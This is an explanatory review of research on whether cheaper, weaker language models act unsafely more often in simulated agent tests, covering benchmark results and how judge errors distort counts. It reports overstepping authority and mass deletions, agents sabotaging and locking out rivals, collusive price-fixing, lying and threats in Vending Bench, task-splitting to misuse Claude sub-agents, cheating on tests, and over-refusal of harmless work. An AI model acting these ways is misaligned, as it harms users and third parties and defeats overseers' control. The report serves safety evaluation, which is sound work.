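# Weaker language models in multi-agent simulations: how often they behave unsafely

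## What counts as a weaker model and as a safety failure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, usually with tools such as email, files or a web browser. Organisations increasingly run several agents at once, often giving the hard parts of a job to a strong, expensive model and the rest to a cheaper one. Researchers have used simulations to study whether the cheaper model makes the whole system less safe. In these simulations, agents deal with invented customers, invented tools and one another, so mistakes do no real harm. Several studies report that weaker models behave unsafely more often, while others report the opposite. Some of that disagreement is real, but much of it arises because researchers mean quite different things by "weaker" and "unsafe".

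The safety of weaker models matters because people don't use the best model for every job. One reason is price. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* sets the smaller model's price by the token, which is a word or part of one. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a million tokens cost $0.10 as input and $0.50 as output. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, this is a tenth of the previous Haiku's price and the same as OpenAI charges for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. Another reason is speed. Anthropic recommends Haiku for voice agents and live support, which need fast answers. It also recommends Haiku as a sub-agent, which does pieces of work assigned by a larger model called the orchestrator.

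Delegating work to weaker models can save a lot of money. In *Delegent*, Lin (2026) kept one of the strongest available models in charge of long coding tasks and had a small model do chores such as running tests. This cut spending on the strong model by 67% with no loss in task performance, and a model small enough for a laptop saved nearly as much. These figures don't measure safety, and Wang and Mannby (2026) give some reason to worry about it in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*.

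### How a simulated test works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a model that works in a loop, repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool, and observing the result. This loop makes testing an agent different from testing a chatbot, because the harm may come from an action, such as a bank transfer, rather than from text.

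Suppose a letting agency has an agent that returns deposits to tenants who have moved out. The agent can look up tenancy records, send email and order bank transfers. A tester writes a scenario that sets out the flat, the £900 deposit, what each party wants, the tools, and a list of safe and unsafe outcomes. The outcome is safe if the agent checks a new account number against the records before paying, and unsafe if it pays without checking. A second language model plays the tenant and follows a goal that the agent cannot see. A third simulates the bank's replies. One full run of the scenario is an episode. A judge model then compares the record of the episode with the list of outcomes and decides whether the episode was unsafe. If the tester runs 20 episodes and the judge marks 6 unsafe, the risk ratio is 6/20, or 0.30.

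Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) use the terms this way in *HAICOSYSTEM* and mark an episode unsafe overall if it is unsafe on any one of several dimensions, from tool use to legal rights. In this literature, a model's "risk ratio" is the proportion of its episodes that are unsafe. If a cheaper model is unsafe in 9 of 20 episodes and the model it is compared with is unsafe in 30% of episodes, their risk ratios are 0.45 and 0.30. An epidemiologist would instead divide 0.45 by 0.30 and report a single risk ratio of 1.5.

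A single proportion of unsafe episodes hides how the failures differ. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examines what went wrong in 170 episodes, from 12 models, that the judge had already marked unsafe. In 79 of them, the agent had overstepped its authority or skipped a confirmation. In 93, the first unsafe act came within the agent's first two turns, so the length of the conversation can't have had much to do with more than half of these failures.

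### What "weaker" can mean

A weaker model may have fewer parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and comparing those two is about the cleanest test of size available to outsiders, since most commercial developers keep their parameter counts secret. A weaker model may also be an older one. GPT-3.5-turbo, a common choice for the weak model in this literature, was OpenAI's mainstream model in 2023. "Weaker" can also refer to the small-tier model, the cheaper and faster version that a developer sells beside its strongest one, which is usually what a deployer is choosing. In the rest of this report, "weaker" means that a model scores lower on general capability tests than the others in the same comparison.

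A model that is weaker in one of these senses is often not weaker in another. According to Anthropic, the small-tier Haiku 3.5 beat Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks, and Haiku 4.5 matched the mid-tier Sonnet 4 on coding, computer use and agent tasks. A current small-tier model may well outscore the model that an earlier study used as its strong one. So a result about GPT-3.5-turbo does not apply to Haiku 5.5 merely because both were the cheap option when released.

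Which models count as weaker can change even within one paper. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that more capable models are generally safer. On its overall score, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro average 71 to 75, GPT-5.2 Pro and Qwen3-Max 68 to 72, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B 63 to 68. It then reports that stronger models tend to leave out tool calls they should have made, while weaker ones call the wrong tool or repeat a call. But in this second comparison, GPT-OSS-120B, from the bottom group, is counted as strong, and Qwen3-Max, from the middle group, is counted as weak. The difference in how the models fail looks solid, but it is much less clear that it is a difference between strong and weak models.

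None of the four meanings is the same as weak safety training, which means less training to refuse harmful requests and act carefully. The clearest example is Haiku 4.5. When Anthropic released it in October 2025, the company's automated assessment found a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developer intends) than in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Weaker models don't always do better, however. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the mid-tier Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most such measures but fell short of the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Both results come from a developer testing its own products, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to favour its cheaper model one year and its more expensive ones the next.

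The studies are hard to interpret because more capable models have usually also had better safety training. Zhou and colleagues found that bigger models were safer, and in explaining this they cite Meta's own account that its bigger models had more careful safety training. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, shows a link between capability and safety that is clearest among proprietary models. It attributes the link to safety tuning, better reasoning and better instruction following, but there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

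Deployers should care whether raw ability or safety training prevents the failures. They would have to pay for a stronger model if it is ability, but could use a cheap model with good safety training if it is the training. Comparing two off-the-shelf models can't show which is responsible, because the models differ in both.

### Three kinds of failure under one count

The letting agency's six unsafe episodes may have been any of several kinds of failure. One is misuse, where the agent helps someone with a harmful aim, such as a former flatmate who poses as the tenant to get someone else's £900. Another is operational failure, where mistaken or careless use of tools causes harm, as when the tenant is honest but the agent mixes up two records. A third is exploitation, where the agent pursues its own gain, or its user's, at somebody else's expense. For example, an agent instructed to keep the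 landlord's costs down might make up a cleaning charge and hold back £200. The judge would be right to mark any of these unsafe, and the risk ratio would be 0.30 in each case.

There is no reason to expect greater capability to change all these kinds of failure in the same direction, and in at least one comparison it didn't. In its April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with the less capable Opus 4.6. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often. Its reckless or destructive actions were unusually rare but tended to have worse consequences. In a competitive setting, when prompted to optimise only for a given goal, early versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6.

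When a user tries to misuse a model, a stronger model is more likely to work out the user's aim from a series of innocent-looking questions, and its developer has probably put more effort into training it to refuse. But any help it does give a bad actor is more useful. Even a weak model can be capable enough to carry out a harmful request, as tests of phone-operating agents show. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates unsafe choices from failures to do anything useful. On tasks where the agent should refuse a harmful instruction, three of the models it covers, two of them with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, took the unsafe action in 67% to 70% of cases and the safe one in at most about 5%. In the remaining cases they did nothing useful.

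A capable agent gets further into a task than a weaker one and changes more things on the way, so it can cause more operational failures even if it is better at choosing the right tool and checking a record before paying. *LiveClawBench* (2026) deducts points for side effects such as leaked credentials and destructive changes. Kimi-K2.7-Code, which ranked highest for capability, scored 51.3 out of 100 on the safety cases, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. According to the paper, capable models may alter lasting files or pass on sensitive information in pursuit of the user's goal. There are only 12 safety cases, so the exact order of the models is weak evidence, but the explanation is believable.

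Severity also matters, and a risk ratio measures only how often failures occur. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering guides, in which a careful veteran may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the veteran leads more dangerous climbs.

More capable models may be better at exploitation, because lying well and spotting a chance to fix prices both take some skill, but training also seems to affect whether they do it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models there lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks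 and for resistance to hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Capability may have made the cartels possible, but on this account the tendency to form them came from training.

Capability can also help agents resolve a conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language and did not know about the others. Every model tested soon turned to sabotage. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs still ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, the Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Mythos 5 would therefore look far safer than the older models if runs were scored only on how they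 ended, but the difference would be much smaller if they were scored on whether any sabotage took place.

### Two senses of "multi-agent"

Many of these tests examine only one agent. The tenant and the bank are also language models, but their role is to give the agent something to react to, and the tester can keep the same model in those roles throughout. In principle, any change in the risk ratio then comes from the tested agent. Zhou and colleagues use this design. In the other kind of test, several agents have work of their own, either as a team or in competition. Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to failures that arise between two or more AI agents and treat dealings between an agent and a human as secondary, so a model that merely stands in for a human customer would not fit their category well. Both kinds of test are called multi-agent simulations, but a result from one doesn't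 automatically hold in the other.

If the tenant also has an agent, and the two agents negotiate the deposit, their interaction can produce failures that neither agent would produce alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) provides the standard classification of such failures, based on the agents' goals. As *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises it, agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude where cooperation is unwanted. Miscoordination will mostly show up as operational failure, while exploitation tends to come from conflict and collusion. Price-fixing is the clearest example. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had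 no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Misuse can also be spread over several agents. Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. Anderson cites a hacking group that used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which Claude sub-agents carried out. A tester who ran each piece as a separate scenario would have found very little to mark as unsafe.

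## Later scenario tests with newer models

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were safer. Tests of newer models in 2025 and 2026 only partly support this. The latest proprietary models tend to behave more safely than older ones and than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But a developer's small model is often about as safe as its large one, and in one study two versions of the same large model refused harmful requests at very different rates.

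Most of this evidence is indirect because nearly all of these studies test one agent at a time. Some surround the agent with simulated people, while others give it only simulated tools. Only one, a simulation of guests at a party, includes several agents with their own plans.

### Where stronger models were safer

In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) put a single agent in a sealed environment with real office tools, including a file system, a web browser and working copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some of whom tried to manipulate the agent. In one of the 356 tasks, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several of the seven models tested did so.

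In episodes where the agent met some danger, a judge model marked Claude Sonnet 4 unsafe 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 51%, GPT-5 53%, DeepSeek-V3 62%, DeepSeek-R1 63%, GPT-4o 66% and o3-mini, a small-tier model, 73%. The two Claude models and GPT-5 were significantly safer than the other four, but the differences within each group could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was no safer than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't.

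The models' ranking by unsafe rate changes with the kind of failure. When the user was openly malicious, Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in 30% of tasks and o3-mini in 81%. When the user meant no harm and the danger lay in the task itself, Sonnet 3.7 had the highest unsafe rate of all seven models, at 86%.

The order also changes if the test counts damage instead of attempts. The judge model read the whole record and counted unsafe acts that the agent started but didn't finish. A separate script checked only the final state of the files and websites. By the script's count, Sonnet 4 was unsafe in 49% of episodes and GPT-5 in 52%, while the other five models were at 32% or 33%. One plausible reason is that a more capable agent finishes more of the harmful things it starts. However, Sonnet 3.7 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it completed nearly as many tasks correctly as Sonnet 4 but did far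 less damage.

*LPS-Bench* found a much wider gap between models. It tested 13 models on 570 cases, each with one agent, a set of simulated tools and a user who was either careless or hostile. On average across seven kinds of work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 79% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 68% and Gemini 3 Pro in 61%. The two DeepSeek models were safe in 13% and 15% of cases, and the four smaller Llama and Qwen models in between 3% and 6%.

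Model size explains very little of that gap. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the safe rate of Llama 3.1 from 3.3% to 4.7%, and going from 8 billion to 32 billion raised that of Qwen3 from 5.2% to 6.1%. A new release could matter far more. GPT-5 was safe in 34% of cases and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released three months later, in 68%. The safe rate rose from 31% to 82% with hostile users, but only from 38% to 50% with careless ones. This looks more like the result of better training against manipulation than of a large gain in general ability, though comparing finished models can't prove it.

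Greater capability gave almost no protection when an instruction left out something important. In one case, the user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" without saying who they are. The safe course is to ask, but agents usually guessed. Across cases like this, the average safe rate was 7%. Sonnet 4.5, the safest model overall, scored 6%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 12%.

In a more recent test, a leading proprietary model also acted unsafely less often than open-weight models. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which covers 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 17% of cases and the open-weight models in 37% to 52%. Models that *AURA-Eval* classes as safety-tuned ranged from 25% to 48%. When the request could be fulfilled safely, the frontier models (the most capable ones available) were unsafe in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 12% to 22% for open-weight models. When it couldn't,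 and the agent had to hold back or step in, even the frontier models were unsafe in 27% to 40% of cases.

### The one test with several agents

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (Vera, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) provides the only direct evidence here about agents that influence one another. The researchers simulated five guests at a party from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. Each guest started with an hourly plan full of dangerous activities, such as jumping from a roof into a swimming pool, each paired with a picture. The guests moved around, talked and remembered what had happened. At regular intervals, each guest reviewed its plan and could propose a safer alternative, which a separate judge model approved or rejected.

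Over eight scenarios, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, made 75% of their unsafe plans safe. The figure was 58% for agents running on a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters and 55% for those on GPT-4o mini. The Qwen agents kept most of their dangerous activities until about three quarters of the way through the night, while the Claude agents dropped theirs early.

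Three models and eight scenarios are too few to establish a trend, and the percentages don't measure recognition of danger alone. GPT-4o mini changed one activity because the picture showed a castle when the plan called for a beach, a mismatch unrelated to safety. The judge model also prompted some changes. In one run, the guests kept praising a jump between rooftops and left it in their plans because it suited the mood of the party. They dropped it only after the judge called it extremely dangerous.

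That run shows how a group of agents can sustain a bad idea, which a test of one agent would miss. But all the reported percentages come from groups of five, so they can't show whether being in a group worsens a weak model's behavior more than a strong model's.

### Small and large models from the same developer

Several studies allow a comparison between cheap and expensive models from the same company, but their results are inconsistent on whether the cheap model is less safe. This comparison is the most relevant one for a deployer who already uses one company's models.

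*ForesightSafety-SAGE* tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios, each run once with a prompt that expressed trust in the agent and once with a prompt that warned it to be careful. In each run, a single agent used simulated tools while a user, played by GPT-5.4, pressed it to cut corners. The average unsafe rate was 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 both stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, exceeded 80%. The result for Haiku 4.5, which comes from outside researchers, is similar to Anthropic's own earlier favorable assessment.

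Other small-tier models were unsafe far more often than Haiku 4.5. In a balanced subset of 224 episodes per model, Haiku 4.5 was unsafe in 4%, Gemini 3 Flash in 45%, GPT-4o mini in 66% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 84%. A deployer could have inferred almost nothing about a model's safety from its tier. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much newer and more capable than GPT-4o mini, was unsafe about as often, in 64% of episodes.

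Haiku had a low unsafe rate, but it refused or stopped in 26% of episodes where it could have made progress safely. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17%, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with an unsafe rate of 16%, did so in 9%. Across the 12 models, though, those with lower unsafe rates usually got further with the legitimate task (the rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

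The models also failed in different ways in the study's sample of 170 unsafe episodes. Nine of GPT-4o mini's ten failures came from acting without the necessary authority, and nine began within its first two turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed just as early, usually by treating a request for information as permission to act. In one episode, the user asked which old files might be worth deleting and pressed for speed, and the model carried out a mass deletion. None of Gemini 3 Flash's ten failures began that early. It more often lost track of the original goal or overlooked the consequences of an action.

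The evidence that weaker models fail earlier in an episode is limited. The sample has 50 episodes from Llama 3.3 and only two from Sonnet 4.6, and Haiku 4.5, one of the safest models, also failed early in six of its eight episodes. If further tests confirmed the pattern, operators could monitor the opening turns of cheaper models most closely.

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied misuse by giving eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. In each test, a single agent worked with a set of 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in length and in how well they hid their purpose. For example, a search for bomb-making materials might appear as one step in an agricultural chemistry project. Models consistently refused less often when the purpose was better hidden.

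Larger models did not consistently refuse more harmful tasks than smaller ones. GPT-5 refused 78% and GPT-5 mini 76%. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 58%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 39%. Qwen3-32B refused 16%, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions refused 74%. As with Haiku, some of GPT-5 mini's refusals may reflect a general tendency to refuse tasks. When Ma and colleagues supplied the right tool for every step, GPT-5 mini refused 35% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 18%.

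Mistakes in choosing tools follow a similar pattern, at least among models above a certain capability level. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) placed decoys among an agent's tools and recorded how often eight models chose them. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose decoys slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.1% against 4.9%). The two Anthropic models chose them least often, and the mid-tier GPT-4.1 chose them most often of the six commercially hosted models.

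Two open models with 8 billion parameters fell for one type of decoy 25% and 29% of the time, while the hosted models fell for it less than 1% of the time on average. Another type fooled the hosted models in 22% of cases, about as often as it fooled the small ones. These results suggest that very weak models make some mistakes that better models rarely make, but that above some level of capability, the developer matters more than the tier. Eight models are too few to show where that level lies.

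### Capability as a magnifier

Ma and colleagues found no simple relationship between capability and safety. They argue that capability magnifies a model's existing safety tendencies. Their main example is two Qwen3 models with 235 billion parameters each, the most capable in the study. The one tuned to follow instructions refused 74% of harmful tasks, while the one tuned to reason at length refused 27%. By their argument, the reasoning model is the most dangerous kind, because its safeguards often fail and it is capable enough to carry out a complicated harmful plan.

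The comparison of the two Qwen models is good evidence that training can greatly change safety without a change in size. The evidence for magnification is weaker. Ma and colleagues measured the severity of failures as the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out. The Qwen3 reasoning model averaged 0.69, but the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 0.79.

Qwen3-32B scored higher mainly because it refused less. If refused tasks caused no harm, each model completed roughly 94% of the harmful steps in the tasks it attempted. The smaller model was capable enough to cause the harm. Capability might matter more outside a simulation, where tools break and plans go wrong, but these scores don't show that.

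Some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox". They argue that the extra refusals came from the models' inability to plan long tasks, which produced failures that looked like refusals, rather than from better recognition of danger. If that is right, some of a weak model's apparent safety would disappear once it became more competent.

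*LiveClawBench* tested 17 models as personal assistants, one at a time, in 134 cases built on simulated services such as email. The most capable model wasn't the safest, but GLM-5.1, which had the best safety score, came second for capability, with 74.7 points to the leader's 76.0. This makes the result weaker evidence that more capable models are less safe.

The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret, because it subtracts penalties for harm from the marks for completing the task. An assistant that earns 0.9 for a task but loses 0.4 for leaking a password scores 0.5, the same as one that completes half the task and harms nobody. The score is a reasonable measure of how good an assistant is, but it is not a failure rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages from other studies.

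### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | What the agent deals with | Were stronger models safer? | Strength of the evidence | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Simulated colleagues and customers, real tools | Yes for attempts, no for damage done | Moderate: two distinct groups of models | Misuse and operational failure |
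| *LPS-Bench* | Simulated tools | Yes, though size mattered little | Strong across developers, weak within families | Misuse and operational failure |
| Vera and colleagues | Four other agents | The strongest was, but the smallest wasn't last | Weak: three models | Dangerous plans |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | A simulated user and tools | Partly: one small-tier model was among the safest | Strong for differences between models, weak for their causes | Operational failure under pressure |
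| Ma and colleagues | Simulated tools | No consistent relation | Moderate: eight models, many tasks | Misuse |
| *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* | Tools, some of them decoys | Only when compared with very small models | Weak to moderate: eight models | Operational failure |
| *LiveClawBench* | Simulated services | The leader wasn't safest, but the runner-up was | Weak: 12 safety cases | Operational failure |

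Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The link between capability and safety is clearest when a study compares recent proprietary models with small or older open-weight models. Those models differ in size, age, developer and safety training all at once. When a study compares models from one developer, the link often shrinks or reverses. *LPS-Bench* shows both patterns, with a huge gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Llama but almost none between the small and large versions of Llama.

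*SABER* (2026), which ran 13 models on nine existing safety tests, similarly found that the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters wasn't consistently safer than the one with 35 billion. DeepSeek-R1, despite its strong reasoning, failed in 85% of cases on one of the tests.

Training also seems to matter for reliability. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files and databases. A 400-billion-parameter Llama model was only marginally better than a 32-billion-parameter Granite model on some tasks that required coping with uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3.1 did far better. Roig credits its later training, because the original DeepSeek-V3 had the same architecture but scored lower.

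These were ordinary errors, not safety failures, but some would be dangerous in another job. Agents guessed how a database was organised without looking, or replaced a missing name with a similar one. At the letting agency, substituting a name could send a tenant's £900 to a stranger.

Differences in the kind of failure tested explain more of the disagreement. Refusing a malicious user depends heavily on safety training, which developers can give to small models as well as large ones, and the GPT-5 pair suggests that OpenAI did. Choosing the right tool takes some ability, so the weakest models are at a disadvantage there. Across the 580 scenarios of *GuardianAgentBench*, missing tool calls made up 52% to 57% of the stronger group's failures, while wrong calls or choices made up to 58% of the weaker group's. Almost all the models had trouble with ambiguous instructions. A single figure that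 combines all these failures can therefore make either strong or weak models look better, depending on the study's mix of scenarios.

Some tests also give too much credit for caution. *SABER* found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates close to zero on most of its nine tests. But on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Opus 4.6 complied with only 32% and GPT-5.4 with 54%. An agent at the letting agency that never returned a deposit would have a perfect risk ratio but be useless. The fairest comparisons, such as those in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, report refusals and completed work alongside unsafe behaviour.

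None of the studies that name their models includes Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, the small models a deployer would probably consider at the end of 2026. The results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini show that a small model can be about as safe as the larger model in its family, but they don't show whether this is true of the current small models.

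## How the failures are counted, and what distorts the count

A deployer who wants to know how safe Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna is will probably have to test it. The result will depend on the model and on how the tester counts failures. Some common ways of counting make weaker models look safer, and others more dangerous, even when the agents behave identically.

### Agents that fail before they can do harm

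An agent that can't work out how to log in to the bank won't send a deposit to the wrong person. Suppose a tester gives two agents the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent got far enough to do harm | 50 | 90 |
| Tasks where it did something unsafe | 35 | 45 |
| Conditional failure rate | 70% | 50% |
| Unsafe rate over all 100 tasks | 35% | 45% |

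The weaker agent looks worse than the stronger one on the conditional failure rate, which counts only the tasks where harm was possible, but better on the rate over all tasks. The conditional rate is a better guide to how carefully an agent acts, while the overall rate is a better guide to how much harm to expect from 100 tasks today. The weaker agent's overall failure rate could rise if someone simplified the login page, because the agent would then get far enough to cause harm in more tasks.

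Leaving out tasks that end early also distorts comparisons in real data. In the simulated office of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, between 35% and 49% of each model's tasks ended before the agent met any danger, typically because it got lost on a website, couldn't log in or misused a tool. The published unsafe rates exclude those tasks. Including them lowers GPT-5's rate from 53% to 34% and DeepSeek-R1's from 63% to 32%, so GPT-5 goes from clearly safer than DeepSeek-R1 to slightly less safe. Claude Sonnet 4 still has the lowest rate (30%) and o3-mini the highest (41%), but the gap between them is about half as large.

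Conditional rates also have a weakness, because they compare the agents on different tasks. The 50 tasks that the weaker agent got through were probably the simpler ones, and nobody knows what it would have done in the rest. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both reached the danger is fairer, but it leaves out the harder tasks.

Failing early is sometimes harmful. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent asked to book a hotel room for a user with allergies. It couldn't operate the booking tool, so it did no harm and counted as safe. In another of their scenarios, an agent monitoring an athlete's heart rate misused the monitor and missed an abnormal reading, which was the harm the scenario was about. A tester therefore has to decide for each scenario whether doing nothing is safe.

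### One bad mark is enough

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, simulate the tools and judge each episode. As judge, it scored five kinds of risk from 0 (none) to −10 (worst). One covered the bad outcomes listed for the episode's scenario, and the others were operational, content, societal and legal risk.

The rule that one negative score makes an episode unsafe can greatly inflate the total if different risks appear in different episodes. GPT-4-turbo's failures tended to fall in the same episodes. Its rates on the five kinds of risk ran from 14% to 46%, and 49% of its episodes had at least one negative score. If the risks had been independent, the figure would have been 79%.

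For most models, counting any bad mark as unsafe adds only a few points to the rate for the scenario's own list of bad outcomes, but it adds much more for the smallest models. On that list alone, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was unsafe in 59% of episodes and the 70-billion version in 60%. When any bad mark counts, the rates are 71% and 62%. Operational risk probably accounts for most of the difference, since the small model failed on it in 45% of episodes and the larger one in 32%. So whether the small Llama is less safe than the larger one depends on whether clumsy tool use counts. It is reasonable to count it, but its effect is easy to miss in a single total.

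Counting an episode as unsafe if it fails on any of five kinds of risk also increases false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged each kind of risk 3% of the time, independently, it would mark 14% of safe episodes as unsafe (1 − 0.97⁵).

Minor failures count in full, too. In one episode, a simulated influencer asked the agent to post a file of tweets. The agent offered to let her review them first, but she told it to post them as they were, and it did. One tweet asked why people have to be so stupid. The judge gave the agent −8 for failing to screen the tweets, and the episode counts as much as one where an agent prescribes a controlled drug without verification. Some readers wouldn't consider posting that tweet a safety failure.

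Average scores take severity into account, and they can rank models differently from the overall risk ratio. The small Llama 3.1 had a higher risk ratio than the 70-billion-parameter version, but its average score on the scenario's own list of bad outcomes was milder, at −3.61 compared with −4.07.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge model can miss unsafe episodes and can also raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe episodes that it marks unsafe. Its specificity is the share of safe episodes that it marks safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between these figures and the raw count, which in terms of unsafe episodes is:

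observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the unsafe episodes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Unless the misses and the false alarms happen to cancel out, the observed rate is wrong, and running more episodes won't fix it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation for the true rate, a correction that it traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

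true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Zhou and colleagues had people check 100 episodes by hand and found that their judge's overall verdict was right about 91% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.91, correcting for its errors would raise GPT-3.5-turbo's risk ratio from 0.67 to 0.71 (0.58/0.82) and leave GPT-4-turbo's at 0.49 (0.40/0.82). GPT-4-turbo's ratio would not change because, when the true ratio is near 0.5, a judge with equal error rates makes about as many misses as false alarms. The gap between the models would grow from 18 to 22 percentage points.

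A single accuracy figure doesn't determine the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If 60 of the 100 checked episodes were truly unsafe, a judge that never raised a false alarm but caught only 85% of the unsafe episodes would be right 91% of the time. So would a judge that caught every unsafe episode but passed only 77.5% of the safe ones. With the first judge, the corrected rates are 79% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58% for GPT-4-turbo. With the second, they are 57% and 34%. The same accuracy figure is therefore compatible with true rates more than 20 percentage points apart for the same model.

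In these examples, the gap between the two models is similar with either judge (21 points with one and 23 with the other). A judge that gets the failure rates wrong can still compare models reliably, but only if it makes the same mistakes with both, and there is some evidence that judges don't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with their script for detecting damage. Among episodes where harm was possible, the share that the judge rated safe even though the script found damage was 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, 14% for GPT-5, 9% for Sonnet 3.7, and 6% to 7% for the other four models.

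Adding these missed cases to the judge's count raises Sonnet 4's failure rate from 49% to 64% and DeepSeek-R1's from 63% to 69%, which narrows the gap between them from 14 points to 5. Sonnet 3.7 becomes the safest of the seven models, at 60%. These figures assume that the script was always right, which it may not have been. Still, a judge that misses more of the stronger models' failures would make those models look safer than they are, and many of these studies do report that stronger models are safer. The missed cases were often in tasks involving security or passwords, where the unsafe step can be a small detail in a long record.

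Human checkers don't fully agree about what is unsafe either. Zhou and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people that is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.67 on four kinds of risk but only 0.41 on operational risk, where it seems most natural to expect weak models to fail. If each checker marks 35% of episodes unsafe, which was the average operational rate across the models, a kappa of 0.41 means that they agree on about 73% of episodes, compared with about 55% by chance. The correction formula nevertheless assumes that each episode has one true answer.

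Zhou and colleagues ran a useful check on their judge, GPT-4o, by scoring the episodes again with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results are hard to interpret. The two judges' rates are identical to two decimal places for ten of the twelve models in the comparison. Two judges that each make mistakes should rarely match that closely, so some of the figures may have been carried over by accident. The GPT-4o rates in this comparison also differ from those in the main results, although the judge is nominally the same. The small Llama 3.1 is at 0.84 instead of 0.71. GPT-4-turbo is at 0.53 instead of 0.49 and GPT-3.5-turbo at 0.64 instead of 0.67, which cuts the gap between them from 18 points to 11. The paper's introduction gives another figure for GPT-3.5-turbo, 75%. GPT-4-turbo is safer in every version, but the size of its lead is much too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

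The remedy is to check more episodes by hand and to report sensitivity and specificity separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calls the hand-checked episodes a calibration set and argues that the published margin of error should include the uncertainty from this set. With a set of 60 unsafe and 40 safe episodes, and a judge that is right on 91% of each, uncertainty about the judge's accuracy is enough to put a margin of about 7 points either side of GPT-3.5-turbo's corrected 71%, however many episodes the tester runs.

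A simpler option is to say whether the count is probably too high or too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this when it measured how often models tried to cheat in its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples people had found by hand, and presented the rates as lower bounds.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

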